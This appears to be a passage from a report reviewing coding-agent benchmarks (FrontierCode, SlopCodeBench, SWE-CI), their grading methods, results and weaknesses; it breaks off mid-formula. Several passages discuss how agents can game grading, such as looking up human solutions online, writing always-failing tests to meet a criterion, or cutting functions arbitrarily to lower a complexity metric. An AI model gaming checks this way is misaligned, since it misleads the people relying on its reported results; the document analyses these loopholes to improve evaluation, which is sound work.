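Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, asked maintainers to write criteria for grading patches, which the reviewers behind SWE-Shield's rules had not set out to do. In June 2026 it released FrontierCode, a benchmark of 150 tasks from 36 open-source repositories (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). Each task has a list of what a patch must do before the project would merge it. Cognition can apply these lists to each new model, whereas METR's maintainers had to read every patch themselves.

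### How Cognition built the tasks

More than 20 maintainers wrote the 150 tasks for projects they help run, spending over 40 hours on each task, or at least 6,000 hours in total. Some tasks combine several related pull requests, and others began as a maintainer's own request.

The task descriptions are about a third as long as those in SWE-bench Pro. The agent also receives the project's guidelines on testing, formatting and style, much like those in an AGENTS.md file, and has to work out the rest from the code, as a new human contributor would. The patches are smaller than those in DeepSWE, but the tasks are harder for agents. Lu and colleagues deliberately made the tasks difficult through demanding criteria rather than long patches.

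### Six ways to check a patch

FrontierCode's injected tests work much like SWE-bench's hidden tests. The grader copies test files into the repository, runs them and then removes them.

Commands cover the routine checks that many projects already run on every pull request: whether the program builds, the formatting follows the project's rules, and old features still work. The patch passes if the command returns 0, the usual signal for success.

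FrontierCode also grades the tests that the agent writes by running them on the original code and requiring them to fail. Suppose an agent raises the online shop's free-delivery threshold from £50 to £60 and adds a test with an order of £80. That order ships free under both rules, so the test passes on the old code and doesn't check the change. A test that checks for a delivery charge on a £55 order fails on the old code. This requirement is a useful minimum, but it is easy to meet when the task is a new feature, because a test that calls a function the agent has just created will fail on the old code whatever it checks. A test that always fails would also meet the requirement, and would be accepted unless another criterion runs it on the finished patch.

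Scope checks penalise an agent for changing more than it needs to. They can list files that the agent may edit, must leave alone or must delete, and they can cap the number of changed lines or files. A language model can also check that the changes stay within, say, a single function. This matters to reviewers because a three-line fix is hard to assess when it comes with 40 reformatted files.

Adapted tests address the problem OpenAI found in the Pylint task, where the hidden tests required a function called `get_annotation`. A Cognition tool named mutagent uses a language model to edit the tests to match whatever names or error messages the agent chose, then runs them as usual. SWE-bench Pro instead gives agents the names in advance. Cognition's method leaves that choice to the agent, but the language model's edits can introduce grading errors. Mutagent can edit the agent's code as well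 as the tests, so an edit that loosened a test or accidentally fixed a bug would turn a failure into a pass. Lu and colleagues do not report how often this happens.

For qualities such as readability or a preferred design, an LLM judge scores the patch against a written criterion, and the patch passes if the score reaches a set threshold.

### From criteria to a score

The maintainer gives each criterion a weight and marks it as a blocker or a non-blocker. A blocker is a criterion that a patch must meet for the maintainer to merge it. Blockers include correctness and can include performance or scope. Non-blockers are usually matters such as style, type safety and readability. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise, its score is the total weight of the criteria it meets.

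In a hypothetical case, the shop asks for the £60 threshold and wants the checkout, the email and the invoice to share one rule. Two agents submit patches, which receive the following grades under invented criteria.

| Criterion | Method | Blocker? | Weight | Patch A | Patch B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct charge on orders of £55, £60 and £80 | Injected tests | Yes | 30 | Pass | Pass |
| Shop builds and old features work | Commands | Yes | 20 | Pass | Pass |
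| Agent's tests fail on the old code | Agent's own tests | Yes | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| Search page left alone | Scope | Yes | 10 | Pass | Fail |
| All three parts call one function | LLM judge | No | 15 | Pass | Pass |
| Names are clear | LLM judge | No | 10 | Fail | Pass |
| **Score** | | | 100 | **90** | **0** |

Each patch satisfies criteria worth 90 points. Patch A has unclear names, but they would not stop a merge, so it scores 90. Patch B scores 0 because it also tidied the search page, which nobody had asked for.

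Cognition reports an average score and a pass rate, the share of patches that clear every blocker. It runs each model five times on every task at each available level of reasoning effort, and publishes the result for the best level. If an agent produced patch A three times and patch B twice, its pass rate would be 60 per cent and its score 54 per cent. The score cannot exceed the pass rate, and is lower whenever a passing patch misses a non-blocker.

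Confusing the score with the pass rate makes agents look worse than they are. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) takes a score of 13.4 per cent to mean that maintainers would reject the other 86.6 per cent of pull requests. If the passing patches earned 80 per cent of the available weight on average, the pass rate would be nearly 17 per cent. The difference is small, but it grows with the score. At a score of 50 per cent, the same assumption gives a pass rate of 62.5 per cent.

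### The `LOG_WARNING` task

Lu and colleagues publish one task in detail. It comes from jsonschema, a C++ program that prints warnings from many places in its code. The agent has to write a function called `LOG_WARNING()` and use it for all of these warnings. The function must add the prefix "warning:" and always print to standard error, the channel programs use to report problems.

Some warnings run over several lines. The maintainer wanted the whole message to go through the new function, as in this simplified version:

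```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n"
              << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's model, consistently sent only the first line through the function and printed the rest directly to standard error, which C++ calls `std::cerr`:

```cpp
LOG_WARNING() << "This removes the identifiers.\n";
std::cerr << "Other files may need them.\n";
```

Both versions print the same text because `LOG_WARNING()` currently writes to standard error too, so no test of the program's output could tell them apart. But if the project later changes `LOG_WARNING()` to save warnings in a file, the first line of each long warning will go to the file while the rest still appears on the screen. The agent has repeated the assumption that warnings go to standard error in every long warning, just as the first agent in the shop example repeated the delivery rule in three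 parts of the program.

The criterion is a blocker, so the patch scores zero however well it does on everything else, which is severe. The instructions say that warnings always go to standard error, so the agent relied on something the maintainer had promised. They also call for the function wherever the code prints "warning:" followed by a message, which could be read literally as covering only the first line. A human contributor would probably fix the problem in a few minutes after one review comment, but the agent gets no review. Still, the function is meant to keep the decision about where warnings go in one place, and the agent's version defeats that purpose. I doubt many maintainers would dispute that the agent's version is worse, though they might well disagree about whether it deserves zero.

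### Results across three versions

The 150 tasks form three nested sets. Diamond contains the 50 hardest, Main the 100 hardest, and Extended all 150. Claude Opus 4.8 led on each set in June 2026. Kimi K2.6 was the best open-weight model.

| Model | Diamond (50) | Main (100) | Extended (150) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 13.4% | 34.3% | 51.8% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 3.8% | 16% | 37% |

On Diamond, GPT-5.5 scored 6.3 per cent and Gemini 3.1 Pro 4.7 per cent. GPT-5.5 used as little as a quarter of the tokens that Opus 4.8 did.

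The sets overlap, which obscures how much the tasks vary in difficulty. Subtracting each set from the next gives Opus 4.8 about 13 per cent on the hardest 50 tasks, 55 per cent on the middle 50 and 87 per cent on the easiest 50, compared with about 4, 28 and 79 per cent for Kimi K2.6. The much-quoted 13.4 per cent therefore describes a third of the benchmark, and Lu and colleagues do not explain how they decided which tasks were hardest. If they used the models' own results, that selection partly explains the low score on Diamond. With only 50 tasks, a different set of similar difficulty could also have changed the score by several points.

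The projects are public, so an agent with internet access may be able to find the human solution. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, version 1.1 separates legitimate internet use from consulting sources that contain the solution, and gives zero to runs flagged for consulting those sources. It reports results only for Main and Extended.

In October 2026 Cognition replaced the tasks with a harder set, *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), which draws on 55 per cent more repositories and adds security patches and performance work. The reference solutions change 67 per cent more files and 89 per cent more lines than those in version 1.1. The tasks also have 43 per cent more blockers, many of which concern thoroughness, meaning unstated requirements that the agent should infer. For example, if the instructions describe a bug in one part of the code and a neighbouring part has the same bug, a thorough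 agent fixes both. An agent now has to judge how far a request extends, since it can break a thoroughness rule by doing too little or a scope rule by doing too much.

| Model | Version 1.1 (Main) | Version 2.0 | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
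| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

In November, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reported a score of 49.1 per cent for Claude Fable 5.2 on version 2.0, the highest in its comparison.

Scores from different versions are not directly comparable. The table shows the same models losing between 9 and 27 points when the tasks changed. Extra blockers alone would lower the scores, because each gives a patch another way to score zero. Version 1.1 had also changed the rules, so the rise from 34.3 per cent in June to 54.6 per cent on that version may not be due only to better models. Fable 5.2's 49.1 per cent is a better result than it appears next to Opus 5.5's 54.6 per cent, which was scored on the older tasks.

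### How much do the quality criteria matter?

One could find out by comparing the full score with the share of patches that work. Needle in the Repo allows this comparison, but FrontierCode's two measures do not. FrontierCode's pass rate excludes some working patches, such as patch B in the shop example. The difference between its pass rate and its score reflects only the non-blockers, so it leaves out cases like `LOG_WARNING`, where a design fault blocks the merge.

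A comparison with DeepSWE, which grades only behaviour, is a rough substitute. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) reports results for seven models on both benchmarks. Six scored between 16 and 26 points lower on FrontierCode 1.1 than on DeepSWE 1.1. The seventh, Cognition's older SWE-1.7, scored 4 points higher on FrontierCode. The two benchmarks have different tasks, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to the quality criteria, and SWE-1.7's result shows how much the choice of tasks affects scores.

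The order of the models also changed. Claude Fable 5.1 rose from sixth of the seven on DeepSWE to second on FrontierCode, while GPT-5.6 Sol fell from third to fifth. Such changes would be expected if some models write better-organised code than their test results suggest. But the top six were within 7 points of each other on DeepSWE, so some of the changes could be due to chance.

Version 2.0 makes the question harder to answer because Cognition describes its thoroughness criteria as correctness conditions. If a model fixes a bug in one place but misses a copy of it elsewhere, for example, the software still behaves wrongly, and a test could catch that. Some of the difference between models' scores on version 2.0 therefore probably reflects how well they work out what the software should do, which matters to users but is distinct from how the code is structured.

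### The claim of 81 per cent fewer errors

Lu and colleagues make this claim in two forms. In their summary, they say FrontierCode has an 81 per cent lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro. Later, they say it makes 81 per cent fewer misclassification errors than "other leading benchmarks", counting false negatives as well as false positives. Both statements could be true only by coincidence, or if one is a loose version of the other.

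They describe the method as an analysis of agent trajectories, the step-by-step records of what agents did. They do not say how many trajectories they examined or who decided whether a patch was correct. The second omission matters more because the error rate is only as reliable as those decisions. If the people who wrote the criteria also judged which patches were correct, the criteria would naturally look accurate.

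The false-positive rate also depends on whether it is a share of all patches or only of accepted ones. Suppose two benchmarks each grade 100 patches. An easy one accepts 60, of which 12 are faulty, and a hard one accepts 10, of which two are faulty. False positives fall from 12 to 2 per cent of all patches, a reduction of 83 per cent, but stay at 20 per cent of accepted patches. When the rate is a share of all patches, a demanding benchmark can therefore appear far more accurate simply because it accepts fewer.

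The claim is plausible in direction, given how much work went into the tasks and how many faults OpenAI found in older benchmarks. It does not support the conclusion that FrontierCode gives the most accurate ranking available, because a ranking's accuracy also depends on the number and choice of tasks. Nor does it show that the quality criteria are right. Lu and colleagues define a false positive as rewarding a wrong solution, so a patch that works but that no maintainer would merge may not count as one. A more direct test would be to ask other maintainers of the same projects whether they would merge patches that clear every blocker, without telling them the result.

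### Quality controls and objections

Cognition's best answer to doubts about its criteria is its testing process. Each task's author acts as a lazy or dishonest programmer, trying to get a passing score with a bad solution. The author also writes a valid solution that differs from the reference, and loosens the criteria if that solution fails. Devin looks for further loopholes. The author then writes four solutions meant to earn different scores between 0 and 100, to check that the grades separate better work from worse. An experienced contributor and a Cognition researcher review the result, and researchers attempt a random selection of the tasks themselves.

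The alternative solution is particularly useful because it tests for the kind of fault that reviewers missed in SWE-bench Verified, though one author can think of only a limited number of alternatives.

#### Whose taste?

The Context's *FrontierCode* (2026) argues that this process makes subjective judgement "more consistent and traceable, not objective". People still decide what counts as good code, but a group of maintainers and Cognition's researchers now does so instead of one annotator.

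This objection has limited force against a mergeability benchmark, because whether a project would merge a patch depends on its maintainers' taste, and they are the right people to ask. Spreading the tasks over 36 repositories also keeps one person's preferences from dominating the score. The objection is stronger against Cognition's description of FrontierCode as a measure of maintainable code in general, since a maintainer may block a patch over a convention that makes no difference to later work.

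The criteria may also differ from what projects actually merge. In 60 per cent of the original tasks and 80 per cent of those in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the pull request that the project accepted. This is partly because Cognition's reviewers kept finding overlooked cases in the accepted code, and in one project an automated audit found a security vulnerability. Correcting such faults makes the benchmark fairer in one way, but some code that maintainers merged might fail as a result. METR corrected its merge rates for strict reviewers, but Lu and colleagues publish no human score that would allow the same correction.

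#### LLM judges

The judges that did poorly in the evaluations Kadam reports rated readability in general. FrontierCode's judges answer narrower questions, such as whether long warnings go through `LOG_WARNING()`, and should do better. The four calibration solutions give some assurance, but the author wrote them, and agents may fail in ways the author didn't think of. SWE-Shield's developers measured how often people agreed with its verdicts, but Lu and colleagues report no such figure. A mistaken verdict on a blocker fails the whole task, while one on a non-blocker only takes a few points off the score.

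#### Private tasks

Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models cannot train on them, and lets other companies submit their models for evaluation. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that tests AI models, favours this approach. It gave FrontierCode 2.0 a weight of 15 per cent in its October index of model capabilities, and 60 per cent of the index now rests on private questions or answers. Privacy protects the benchmark only partly, because the repositories are public and a model may have been trained on the accepted pull request. The reference solutions differ from those pull requests, which reduces the problem a little.

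Outsiders cannot check FrontierCode for faulty criteria the way OpenAI did with SWE-bench Verified. *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* (Ganhotra, 2026) proposes "no leaderboard without an audit trail". The trail would include audit results, any hidden requirements in the tests, checks for leaked answers, and a second score on a cleaner subset where one exists. Cognition has explained its process at length and published one task, but this falls short of the proposed audit trail.

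Outsiders can at least check the scores. At the launch, the AI newsletter Latent Space noted questions about how much the results vary and whether others could reproduce them. Artificial Analysis now runs the 132 tasks of version 2.0 itself, three times each. It uses Cognition's scanner and LLM judge to catch agents that look up solutions, and gives those attempts zero, according to its *AI Coding Agent Benchmarks & Leaderboard*. It measured Gemini 4 Argon at 25.7 per cent, very close to Cognition's 26.3, according to 杨 (2026) in *Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index v5 基准上线*. It also gave 28 per cent to a release of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash labelled 1017, well above the 19.3 Cognition reported for that model, though these may be different releases. Such runs can expose errors in how Cognition runs the benchmark, but any errors in its criteria affect them too.

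#### A company that sells a coding agent

Cognition trains its own models and uses FrontierCode to advertise them. When it launched SWE-2 in September 2026, it led with the model's score of 50.0 per cent on FrontierCode 1.1, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's score at 64 per cent lower cost. In the same table, Cognition reported that SWE-2 scored 27.3 per cent on Terminal-Bench 4, a test of command-line work from another organisation, while Fable 5.1 scored 55.8 per cent.

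A company could unintentionally favour its own model by training it towards the qualities its benchmark rewards. The later results show little sign of this. SWE-2 fell from third to sixth of the eight models when Cognition introduced version 2.0, and a company trying to flatter its product would probably not have released the benchmark in that form. Cognition made SWE-2 by further training Kimi K3, and SWE-2's lead over that model was 5.8 points on version 1.1 and 6.2 on version 2.0. If the training had mainly taught SWE-2 to satisfy the older criteria, its lead should have shrunk on the new tasks, although Cognition wrote both sets.

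## SlopCodeBench: agents extending their own code

A maintainer who blocks a patch because of its structure is predicting that it will cause trouble later. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write programs from scratch and then extend their own code as the requirements grew, so they had to deal with any trouble their earlier code caused. The name comes from "slop", an informal word for plentiful, poor-quality AI output.

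### How the requirements grow

SlopCodeBench contains 36 problems written by hand and split into 196 stages, called checkpoints, with three to eight in each problem. At the first checkpoint, the agent receives a specification and an empty folder. At each later checkpoint, it receives new requirements and the code it wrote earlier, but no record of its earlier reasoning, so it has to read the code to work out how the program is organised.

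The specification covers only what the program does when someone runs it from the command line or sends it a request. The agent chooses the files, functions and data structures, and never sees the tests. It also keeps its own code from one step to the next, so it has to work around a bad early decision or rewrite the code. Some other benchmarks with growing requirements replace the agent's code with a reference solution between steps, so earlier bad decisions don't affect later work.

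In the problem `code_search`, the agent builds a tool for searching source code.

| Checkpoint | New requirement |
|---|---|
| 1 | Search Python files for exact text or a regular expression (a formula for matching text) |
| 2 | Search JavaScript and C++ files too |
| 3 | Find code by its structure |
| 4 | Accept rules that select parts of the code, and fix what they find |
| 5 | Support Go, Rust and Java |

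An early design can fail at checkpoint 3, where search rules may contain placeholders and a repeated placeholder must match the same text each time. The rule `$X == $X` finds `total == total` but not `total == price`. Regular expressions can't do this reliably because they don't identify where each piece of code begins and ends, so the program needs a parser for each language. An agent that kept its Python-specific code in one place can mostly just add parsers at checkpoints 2 and 5, while one that scattered that code through its first version has a lot to rewrite each time.

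One solution ended up with a 117-line function that did nearly everything. In outline:

```python
def find_matches(text, language, rules):
    for rule in rules:
        if rule["kind"] == "exact":
            ...
        elif rule["kind"] == "regex":
            ...
        elif rule["kind"] == "pattern":
            ...
        else:
            ...
```

The agent had dealt with each new kind of rule by adding a branch to the same loop.

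A checkpoint counts as solved only if the program passes all of that checkpoint's tests and all the tests from earlier checkpoints. Orlanski and colleagues call the earlier tests regression tests, but these can include tests that the program has never passed. A bug from the first checkpoint therefore counts against the agent at every later checkpoint until the agent fixes it.

### Erosion and verbosity

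Orlanski and colleagues also compute two static metrics at every checkpoint. Structural erosion measures how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already complex. Each function gets a mass,

mass = *C* × √*L*,

where *C* is its cyclomatic complexity and *L* its number of lines. Erosion is then

(mass of all functions with *C* above 10) ÷ (mass of all functions).

Suppose a program has three functions.

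| Function | Complexity | Lines | Mass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large | 16 | 100 | 16 × 10 = 160 |
| Small | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |
| Small | 4 | 25 | 4 × 5 = 20 |

Only the large function is above the limit, so erosion is 160 ÷ 200, or 0.8. If the programmer splits it into four functions of complexity 5 and 25 lines each, every function is below the limit and erosion drops to 0.

Verbosity is the share of lines that are wasteful or duplicated. A line is wasteful if it matches one of 137 patterns, such as a variable that the program uses only once. It is duplicated if it belongs to a block with the same structure as another block. If a 200-line program has 50 wasteful lines and 30 duplicated lines, and 10 lines are both, its verbosity is 70 ÷ 200, or 0.35.

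Some of the patterns are matters of taste. The paper's example of verbose code includes a list comprehension (a compact Python expression that builds a list) where the researchers would have used the `filter` function, but many Python programmers prefer the comprehension.

### What the sharp threshold implies

The split in the example reduces erosion to 0 without removing any conditions. A function of complexity 16 has 15 conditions, while four functions of complexity 5 have 16 in total. Splitting can still help a reader, especially if each new function has a clear name and a single job, but erosion would also fall to 0 if the programmer cut the function at arbitrary points.

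Erosion can rise just as abruptly when a function crosses the threshold. If the large function had a complexity of 10, erosion would be 0. One more condition would raise its complexity to 11 and erosion to 110 ÷ 150, or 0.73.

*Metrics-in-the-Loop* (Chapados, Gagné and Dziri, 2026) shows that agents can easily lower their erosion scores. The study ran four models on 35 SlopCodeBench problems. After each code change, the agent received a list of the functions it had just edited that had complexity above 6, with a request to simplify them. A comparison group received the same instructions without the measurements. In that group, average erosion ranged from 0.05 for Claude Haiku 5.5 to 0.70 for GPT-6 Luna. With the measurements, average erosion stayed at or below 0.022 at every checkpoint.

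To see how much of the fall in erosion came from splitting functions, Chapados and colleagues took functions that the program called only once and put their code back where the call had been. For three of the models, only 8 to 18 per cent of the improvement remained, so most of it depended on where the agents had drawn the boundaries between functions. Those three models' programs also contained 14 to 21 per cent fewer branches in total, so the agents had done more than move code around.

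### Results

Orlanski and colleagues tested 15 models. No agent solved every checkpoint of any problem. GPT-5.5 did best, solving 29 of the 196 checkpoints (14.8 per cent).

That figure understates the agents' ability, because a single failed test, old or new, fails a checkpoint. GPT-5.5 passed all the new tests at 28.1 per cent of checkpoints. It passed all the core tests, which cover behaviour the specification states or shows, at 66.8 per cent. Most of the other tests cover cases the agent has to infer.

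In half of the problems, GPT-5.5 solved no checkpoints, including the first, where there was no earlier code to build on. Building on bad code is therefore not the only cause of the low scores.

Erosion rose between the first and last checkpoints in 77 per cent of runs, and verbosity in 75.5 per cent. Many functions went far past the complexity limit, though some of the rises in erosion could come from functions that barely crossed it. The average complexity of a program's most complex function grew from 27.5 to 69.0. In the problem `forge`, the main function that Claude Opus 4.7 wrote went from 38 lines and a complexity of 13 to 240 lines and a complexity of 92. The agent first used Python's standard tool for reading command-line options, then replaced it with a hand-written loop containing a nearly identical pair of branches for each of seven options.

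Verbosity increased almost entirely because of copied code. From the start of a problem to the end, the share of duplicated lines rose by 96 per cent, while the frequency of wasteful patterns barely changed.

Erosion rose by an average of 0.026 per checkpoint, or about 0.12 over a problem of typical length. The average across all checkpoints was 0.68, so most of the erosion must have been there from the first checkpoint, when agents were already writing large, tangled functions.

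### Newer models

Snorkel AI, which helped fund the research, publishes a leaderboard called *SlopCode Bench* with results for more recent models. The table shows a selection, with each model's reasoning setting.

| Model and reasoning effort | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, extra high | 16.3% | 0.56 | 0.16 | $3.87 |
| GPT-6 Sol, medium | 15.3% | 0.79 | 0.39 | $1.25 |
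| GPT-6 Astra, medium | 14.8% | 0.70 | 0.23 | $1.33 |
| GPT-5.5, high | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, medium | 14.3% | 0.70 | 0.35 | $0.99 |
| Claude Fable 5.1, extra high | 13.3% | 0.47 | 0.24 | $7.91 |
| Claude Opus 5.5, extra high | 12.8% | 0.50 | 0.24 | $4.17 |

The best score has risen by only three checkpoints since GPT-5.5, which is odd given how far the same models have advanced on other coding benchmarks. The agents may still be missing the same kinds of unstated cases. Some of the tests may also be unfair, as many were in SWE-bench Verified. The agent has to pass each test again at every later checkpoint, so an unfair test at the first checkpoint would make the whole problem impossible to solve. Orlanski and colleagues revised ambiguous tests after trial runs with an agent and checked that every problem was solvable in principle, but they report no attempts by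 human programmers.

Scores also depend heavily on the choice of problems. Dex Horthy, who runs a company that sells tools for working with coding agents, tried six of the problems, which have 30 checkpoints in total. According to Agentic AI Foundation's *Dex Horthy*, Anthropic's Fable and OpenAI's Sol each solved 10 of the 30, more than twice the rate on the full set. Horthy doesn't consider the result statistically conclusive.

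With more reasoning, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 wrote tidier code, at roughly three to four times the cost. Their code wasn't reliably more correct, since Astra solved three more checkpoints and Opus solved three fewer. Of the 34 runs on the leaderboard, GPT-6 Sol at medium effort has the highest erosion and the second-highest share of solved checkpoints.

### Are human programmers better?

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues computed the same metrics for 473 open-source Python repositories, sampling up to 30 commits from each one's history.

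| | Human repositories | Agents' programs |
|---|---|---|
| Average erosion | 0.34 | 0.68 |
| Average verbosity | 0.19 | 0.44 |
| Erosion added per step | 0.005 | 0.026 |
| Verbosity added per step | 0.002 | 0.014 |
| Erosion rose in | 53% | 77% |
| Verbosity rose in | 68% | 75.5% |

The averages differ by a factor of two or more, and only 18 of the 473 repositories are as verbose as the average agent program. But human code also tends to get worse, and the share of repositories that became more verbose is nearly as large as the share of agent runs that did.

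Much of the difference could come from the kinds of programs the two groups wrote. The agents wrote small programs from scratch, mostly tools and services with a main function that reads options and decides what to do. In a program with few functions, that main function can hold most of the mass. A mature repository may have thousands of functions, so one tangled function hardly affects the total. Orlanski and colleagues included hobby projects with fewer than 100 stars, whose average erosion was 0.33, close to the 0.37 of the most popular projects. But this only partly answers the objection, because stars measure popularity rather than size or age.

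The rates of decline are even harder to compare. An agent's step adds a substantial feature and, even late in a problem, changes about 30 per cent of the program's lines, whereas a step in a human repository covers the changes between two sampled commits, which may barely alter a large codebase. The researchers also based some of their verbosity patterns on wasteful code they had seen agents write, so those patterns would turn up more often in agents' code than in human code.

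A fairer test would have human programmers work through the same 36 problems with the same instructions. The instructions matter because the agents' prompt included the line "That is all you need to do" after the instruction to write a program that met the specification.

### Asking for better code

Orlanski and colleagues tested whether different instructions would help. In their "anti-slop" prompt, they told the agent to avoid huge functions, deep nesting, long chains of conditions, needless checks and variables used only once. In the "plan-first" prompt, they included a similar list and told the agent to plan, write a simple solution, make sure it was correct and then refactor it.

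| Model | Prompt | Checkpoints solved | Erosion | Verbosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Basic | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| | Anti-slop | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.55 | 0.40 |
| GPT-5.4 | Basic | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| | Plan-first | 9.7% | 0.39 | 0.30 |
| GPT-5.5 | Basic | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| | Anti-slop | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 |
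| | Plan-first | 8.2% | 0.29 | 0.25 |

Both prompts lowered erosion and verbosity for every model, but although the code started out better, it mostly kept getting worse at about the same rate. Only GPT-5.4 with the anti-slop prompt produced code that improved between the first checkpoint and the last.

The better starting point matters more than the paper's emphasis on the rate of erosion suggests. The anti-slop prompt lowered GPT-5.5's average erosion by 0.28, more than twice what a typical run adds over a whole problem. It also brought GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 below the human average of 0.34. The finding that agents' code is twice as eroded as human code therefore applies to agents that were not asked to write well-structured code.

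The anti-slop prompt may be part of the reason the code kept declining. From the second checkpoint onwards, its instruction to "focus only on adding in the new features" discourages the agent from reorganising old code. It also warns against "a ton of helper methods", though splitting a large function usually creates some. These instructions can't be the whole explanation, because the code also declined under the plan-first prompt, which includes an instruction to refactor at every checkpoint. The complexity reports in Chapados and colleagues' experiment limited erosion more effectively, perhaps because they identified particular functions while the agent was still working on them.

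The share of solved checkpoints fell by an average of 2.4 percentage points with the anti-slop prompt and 3.6 with the plan-first prompt, and costs rose by about 12 per cent. It is uncertain whether the prompts made the code less correct. GPT-5.5's drop from 14.8 to 9.2 per cent is a difference of 11 checkpoints, and because one early bug can make every later checkpoint fail, mistakes in two or three problems could explain the whole drop. With the plan-first prompt, all three models passed the core tests slightly more often than without it.

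### Does the decline cause later failures?

SlopCodeBench shows that two metrics get worse as agents extend their code. Many people further conclude that the worsening code makes later work fail. Snorkel AI's *SlopCodeBench* (2026), which introduces an interview with Orlanski, describes slop building up until the code becomes unmanageable.

Agents perform worse as a problem progresses. The pass rate on core tests fell from 64.6 per cent to 35.5 per cent, and the cost of a checkpoint more than doubled. But the requirements also grow, so later checkpoints might be harder even for an agent working on excellent code.

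Orlanski and colleagues checked how well the metrics at one checkpoint predict the pass rate and cost at the next.

| Metric | Correlation with next pass rate | Correlation with next cost |
|---|---|---|
| Erosion | −0.018 | 0.167 |
| Share of duplicated lines | −0.042 | 0.114 |
| Complexity of the most complex function | −0.117 | 0.356 |
| Lines of code | −0.212 | 0.502 |

Erosion barely predicts whether the next checkpoint will succeed and only weakly predicts its cost. Changing the limit from 10 to 8 or 12, or changing the weight given to length, made little difference. Line count predicted both better, which fits van Deursen's complaint that maintenance metrics add little information beyond code size.

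The experiment by Chapados and colleagues is stronger evidence because it changed erosion directly. When agents received reports on both complexity and gaps in their own tests, erosion nearly vanished, but the share of hidden tests they passed at the final checkpoint changed by −1.7 percentage points (95 per cent interval −3.6 to +0.1). If erosion had been causing many of the failures, correctness should have improved. Most of the reduction in erosion came from splitting functions, though, so the experiment is weaker evidence about deeper changes to a program's design.

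*EvoCode-Bench* (2026), a related benchmark, reports that most agents scored 22 to 40 points higher when they extended code from a reference solution than when they built on their own. Its tests are also cumulative, so an agent that builds on its own code carries forward its own bugs, and part of the gap may have nothing to do with the code's structure. Among the strongest agents, failures more often involved regressions and corrections to earlier requirements.

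Chapados and colleagues expect simpler code to help more as codebases reach millions of lines, and note that SlopCodeBench's programs are orders of magnitude smaller. Horthy's company, HumanLayer, let agents work under light supervision for three or four months and left questionable code in place to see whether they could recover. It ended up archiving the entire codebase, which at 30,000 to 40,000 lines was larger than SlopCodeBench's programs. Horthy blames agents' tendency to copy whatever patterns they find in a repository, but HumanLayer had no comparison codebase that had been kept tidy from the start.

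## SWE-CI: following a real project's history

Agents in SlopCodeBench start from an empty folder, and their programs stay small. *SWE-CI* (Chen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) instead starts agents on established Python projects and has them work towards a version that the project's own programmers reached months later. The main score ignores how the code is organised. Chen and colleagues propose that maintainability can be measured from test results over many rounds of work, because if an agent's code is hard to change, its later rounds should add fewer passing tests and break more old ones. This applies the argument that tests are good enough if testing continues for longer.

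### Where the tasks come from

The "CI" stands for continuous integration, the practice of merging small changes often and running the tests after each one. Chen and colleagues found 4,923 Python repositories on GitHub with a test suite, a permissive licence, more than 500 stars and at least three years of active maintenance. They searched each project's history for stretches in which its outside libraries stayed the same, so that one set-up could run both the first and last versions. They kept those with at least 1,000 changed lines and a last version that passed at least five more tests than the first. That left 137 pairs of versions, from which they took the 100 with the longest histories.

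The 100 tasks come from 68 repositories, and on average 233 days and 71 commits separate the start from the target. The 233 days are project history, not the time an agent spends working, according to Skylenage's *SWE-CI*, the page that hosts the data.

SWE-CI uses only the two end points of the history, so the agents don't retrace those 71 commits. It grades every round with the target version's tests, which means the tests for everything the code will have to do are there from the first round. The benchmark therefore measures whether an agent can keep making progress towards a fixed goal. This is easier than coping with the requirements of a real project, which can change in ways nobody foresaw.

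### The loop

Each round involves two agents, normally running the same model. A program first runs the target tests on the current code. The first agent, called the architect, reads the failures, traces them to the source code and writes a document with one to five of the most urgent requirements. Each requirement specifies the file and the function or class, the behaviour needed and how to verify it, but not how to implement it. The second agent, the programmer, reads the document and edits the code. Then the tests run again. The loop ends when the code passes all the target tests or after 20 rounds.

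Suppose the target version of the online shop accepts gift vouchers, and 15 tests fail at the start. Twelve crash because the voucher file doesn't exist, and three check whether an order still ships free after a voucher reduces its total. The architect has instructions to prioritize missing files and features that others depend on, so it would ask for the voucher file first and leave the free-shipping rule for a later round.

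Two other instructions affect how to read the results. Neither agent may run tests, so the programmer can't tell whether it has broken something until the round ends. As with Needle in the Repo, normal coding agents would catch some of these mistakes themselves. The programmer must make only the changes that the document requires, which discourages refactoring, the way Cunningham expected programmers to repay technical debt.

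### Normalised change and EvoScore

Chen and colleagues score the code after every round by how far it has moved from the start towards the target. Let *n*(*c*) be the number of target tests that a version *c* passes, with *c*₀ the starting version and *c*\* the target. The normalised change is

*a*(*c*) = (*n*(*c*) − *n*(*c*₀)) ÷ (*n*(*c*\*) − *n*(*c*₀)), if *c* passes at least as many tests as *c*₀;

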